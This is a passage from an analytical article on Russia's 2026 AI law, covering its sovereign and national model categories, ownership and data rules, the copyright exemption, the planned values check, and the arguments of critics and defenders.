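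The council is a presidential body separate from Matveeva's directorate. Its part in the law is much better documented than hers, because Denuo names the council, its objections and the provisions that disappeared afterwards. Neither Denuo nor the news reports on the drafts mention the directorate.

The government sent the rewritten bill to the State Duma on 25 June, Vedomosti reported. According to Vesti, the Duma passed it 13 days later, on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September.

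### What the law covers

The law defines AI in almost the same way as the National AI Strategy, but it regulates only large foundation models. According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a note from the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, such a model must serve as a basis for other software, have at least one billion parameters and be able to do many different tasks. Osadchuk gives the same parameter threshold for the strategy.

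The lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that this definition covers YandexGPT and GigaChat, as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It usually does not cover a bank's system for scoring borrowers, because such a system is small and does one job. The law therefore leaves out many systems that make decisions about individual people.

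To get state support, a company must have its model recognised as sovereign or national. For either type, the state or Russian citizens without a second nationality must hold more than 50% of the votes in the developer. The data centres that process users' requests and store the data must be in Russia and belong to Russian companies. The model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The two types differ in how much the developer may borrow.

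| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | The Russian developer controls every stage | The Russian developer sets and changes the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | No such requirement |

Under the ownership rule, a foreign partner could hold just under half of the votes. Denuo sees this as an opportunity for joint ventures.

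Developers of sovereign and national models must take measures to keep their models secure, set rules for their use, updating and retirement, and keep technical documentation good enough for others to assess their safety. Developers of other large models do not have these duties, so the law sets fewer safety requirements for ChatGPT than it would for GigaChat if GigaChat gained either status. Limiting the duties to sovereign and national models makes sense as a condition for state support, but not as a way to reduce risk, because staying out of the scheme does not make a model safer.

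Providers of large models must tell users who owns the results and on what terms users can use them. People who make a video or recording can choose whether to label it. Model providers must make labelling possible, and so must social platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that earlier versions had made labels mandatory.

The support can include money, property, guarantees and information. The most valuable part may be an exemption from copyright. A developer can train a sovereign or national model on protected works without the owner's consent if it obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo expects this use to be free of charge. Ordinary privacy law still covers personal data in these works, so public availability alone does not make it lawful to use that data.

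The provisions on sovereign and national models, labelling and copyright apply only from 1 March 2027. The law makes violators liable, but *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by another law firm, sl.legal, notes that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties.

### Whether the law contains bans

Grigorenko has said that the law contains no bans, which is right for most users. Thotahewage and Tarasenko confirm that the law does not prohibit foreign models, and the drafters removed the one provision that would have banned cross-border services outright. Under this law, a Russian shop can keep using ChatGPT or DeepSeek, although privacy law may restrict what customer data it can send abroad.

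The law does not itself ban foreign AI, but it lets the government decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. If the government reserves hospital information systems for such models, for example, a hospital can no longer choose Gemini for those systems. The government can impose such bans sector by sector without going back to parliament.

The law still does not specify where a sovereign model is compulsory, a question governors raised in February. The explanatory note to the bill refers to "sensitive" areas such as government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be broader.

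Models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027 will be exempt from the restrictions until 1 September 2032, provided that the data stays in Russia. An agency that runs an open Chinese model on its own servers in Moscow could probably keep it for those five and a half years, while one that sends its requests to a service abroad would get no transition period.

### What the by-laws have to settle

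In October, Matveeva said that the by-laws deal with which AI technologies can count as national or sovereign, including whether they meet requirements on national cultural and spiritual values. She gave no criteria, deadline or method of checking in the remarks that Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted.

Matveeva was describing an existing policy. The values requirement was already in the law, and Grigorenko had defended it in July by saying that the government wanted to "give Russian AI its own color". But her account indicates that the officials drafting the by-laws were treating values as part of the definition of a Russian model, along with ownership and server location.

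Matveeva also did not say who was drafting the by-laws. In Russian she used a verb without a subject, roughly "they are now drafting the by-laws", which leaves open whether her own office is involved. The law gives the job to the government, which must set the procedure for granting the two statuses, the values check and the list of reserved sectors. A draft government resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main AI regulator, according to sl.legal. In its summary of powers in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ*, the law firm Firm.One (2026) lists approving the National AI Strategy as the president's task and lists no separate role for his staff.

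When Matveeva spoke, the government had less than five months before the provisions on the two categories took effect. Developers cannot prepare for a check until its criteria exist.

### How a values test could work

Officials could examine a model's training data, its parameters or its answers. The procedure was still in preparation in October, so what follows is inference from the law and from how language models work.

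Testing the training data would be the most direct method, but it fits the law badly. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, writes in *ИИ закон писан* (2026) that both types of model are allowed to train on foreign data, which he considers important for the quality of Russian models. If a by-law required developers to remove foreign texts that conflict with Russian values, it would restore much of the restriction that the government dropped in May. Removing them would also be very expensive, because the training data of a large model can run to trillions of words.

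Inspecting the parameters is not realistic either, because no one can tell from billions of numbers whether a model's answers will be consistent with family or patriotism, two of the values Putin listed in a decree of November 2022.

The remaining option is to test the model's answers. Examiners would put a set of questions to the model and judge the replies against some standard. They would have to decide how many questions to ask, who marks the answers and how many failures to allow. Suppose that a model gives an unacceptable answer once in 1,000 replies and that the test has 1,000 independent questions. The chance that it passes without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Many models would therefore fail a strict test more or less by luck. If this model passed and then answered a million questions a day from the public, it would still give about 1,000 unacceptable answers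 daily.

A developer whose model was trained on foreign data has two main ways to pass the test. It can train the model further on examples of approved answers or put a filter between the model and the user. The filter is cheaper and leaves the model unchanged, so the by-laws need to define whether the test applies to the model alone or to the finished service. They also need a rule for updates, because a model that has passed may answer differently after further training.

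The requirement to comply with Russian law may cause more trouble than the one about values. Values such as mercy and justice are so general that most models would satisfy them on most questions. Russian law is much more specific on some subjects. For instance, it punishes what the state considers false information about its armed forces. A model trained on foreign news will have learned accounts of the war in Ukraine that a Russian publisher could not legally print. Its developer would probably have to suppress or replace those accounts in the model's answers, which would make it less accurate about the war.

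The developer of a foreign open-weights model, one whose parameters are published, has already trained it to answer sensitive questions in a certain way. A Russian company that builds on the model can retrain it, but this may change only the answers to the test questions and leave the old behaviour in place elsewhere.

Such models are common in Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Yandex itself states in its documentation that it started training its Alice AI model from Qwen's weights, which it says took about a tenth of the time needed to start from random weights.

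Under the law, Alice AI could probably qualify as national if Qwen's licence counts as open and Yandex controls the essential characteristics. It could not easily become sovereign, because Yandex would have to be able to repeat all of the training, and Alibaba did the first part. Going by Yandex's own estimate, sovereign status would require roughly ten times as much training time, on hardware that Russia is short of. GigaChat is a better candidate for sovereign status. Its developers say DeepSeek V3 inspired it, but borrowing a published design is different from starting with another company's trained weights.

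Even GigaChat's status as a sovereign model depends on the by-laws. Chernovol reads the law as excluding all foreign programs and infrastructure from a sovereign model. If "infrastructure" included chips, almost no model could qualify soon, since Russia's own Baikal AI accelerators are expected only around 2029 or 2030, according to bne IntelliNews. The law firms' reading is much more workable, because they mention only the location and ownership of the data centres.

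### Arguments for and against the light approach

In *Новый закон создаёт понятные правила для развития ИИ* (2026), Artem Sheikin, a senator who helps lead the upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, argues for a short framework law. He says overly strict rules can slow development, while a lack of clear requirements raises the risks for citizens, business and the state. A framework lets the government adjust the details as the technology changes. He also defends voluntary labelling, saying automatic labels would overburden users and platforms.

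This argument is reasonable for technical details because AI develops quickly, and a parliament that fixed a parameter threshold or a list of security tests would soon have to change it. The argument is weaker for the values test, which depends on political judgements that parliament could have made itself.

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software group InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, criticized the bill for giving the government too much authority and ignoring security. According to bne IntelliNews, she also said that it offers almost no protection for citizens' rights, including the rights to privacy, to protection from automated decisions about their legal status, and to refuse the use of AI. She predicted that it would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex.

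Her point about rights is the strongest of these. Sheikin replies that the law creates a basis for applying the general liability rules. Those rules may help someone claim compensation after harm, but they do not let a person refuse an automated decision beforehand. The by-laws are unlikely to fill this gap, since their main purpose is to define Russian models and determine who gets support.

Her claim about a monopoly goes too far. National status is open to companies that build on foreign open models, and T-Bank and the mobile operator MTS both have such models. But sovereign status does favour the largest developers, which can afford to train from scratch, and Gref and Khudaverdyan sit on the AI commission while their smaller competitors mostly do not. Firm.One warns that state support and reserved sectors could also lead the competition authority to treat the favoured companies as dominant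 and limit how they deal with rivals.

Chernovol's main criticism is that the law promises risk-based regulation but defines no levels of risk. He adds in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) that it does not specify who must assess the risks or who pays for damage. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on a system that sorts job applications than on one with a harmless use. Russia's law instead classifies models by size and origin, neither of which measures how much harm a particular use can do.

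He also objects to the values check because its undefined criteria give officials wide discretion and create a risk of corruption. Publishing the questions and allowing appeals would reduce that risk, but published questions would make the test easier to cheat on. The government would do better to publish the marking rules and keep the questions secret.

Some of the stricter rules may still return. Firm.One reports that work continues on other federal laws on the safe use of AI, such as the March draft. A separate proposal would make AI a strategic activity in which foreign investors need state approval. Firm.One warns that the proposal's wording could cover companies that merely use AI in their products, which would discourage investment more than anything in the AI law itself.

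### Putin's remarks in November 2026

Putin returned to regulation in his AI Journey speech on 26 November, where he also proposed extending the strategy to 2036. He called for effective protection of citizens and infrastructure from AI-related threats but warned against excessive bans, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, parliament's newspaper. He ordered this protection, according to the article's headline, but according to its summary he only spoke of the need for it. A written list of instructions would show whether he gave the government a specific task.

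The warning about bans supports the approach of the 2026 law. The call for protection goes beyond it, because the law mostly deals with where a model comes from. A sovereign model at a power station would not depend on a foreign supplier, but it could still make a mistake that cuts off the electricity. To prevent that, operators need to test any model, domestic or foreign, limit what it can do by itself and give staff a way to take over. In 2021 Matveeva called for "proven domestic solutions" in critical infrastructure, but the AI law is much more precise about whether a model is domestic than about whether it is proven.
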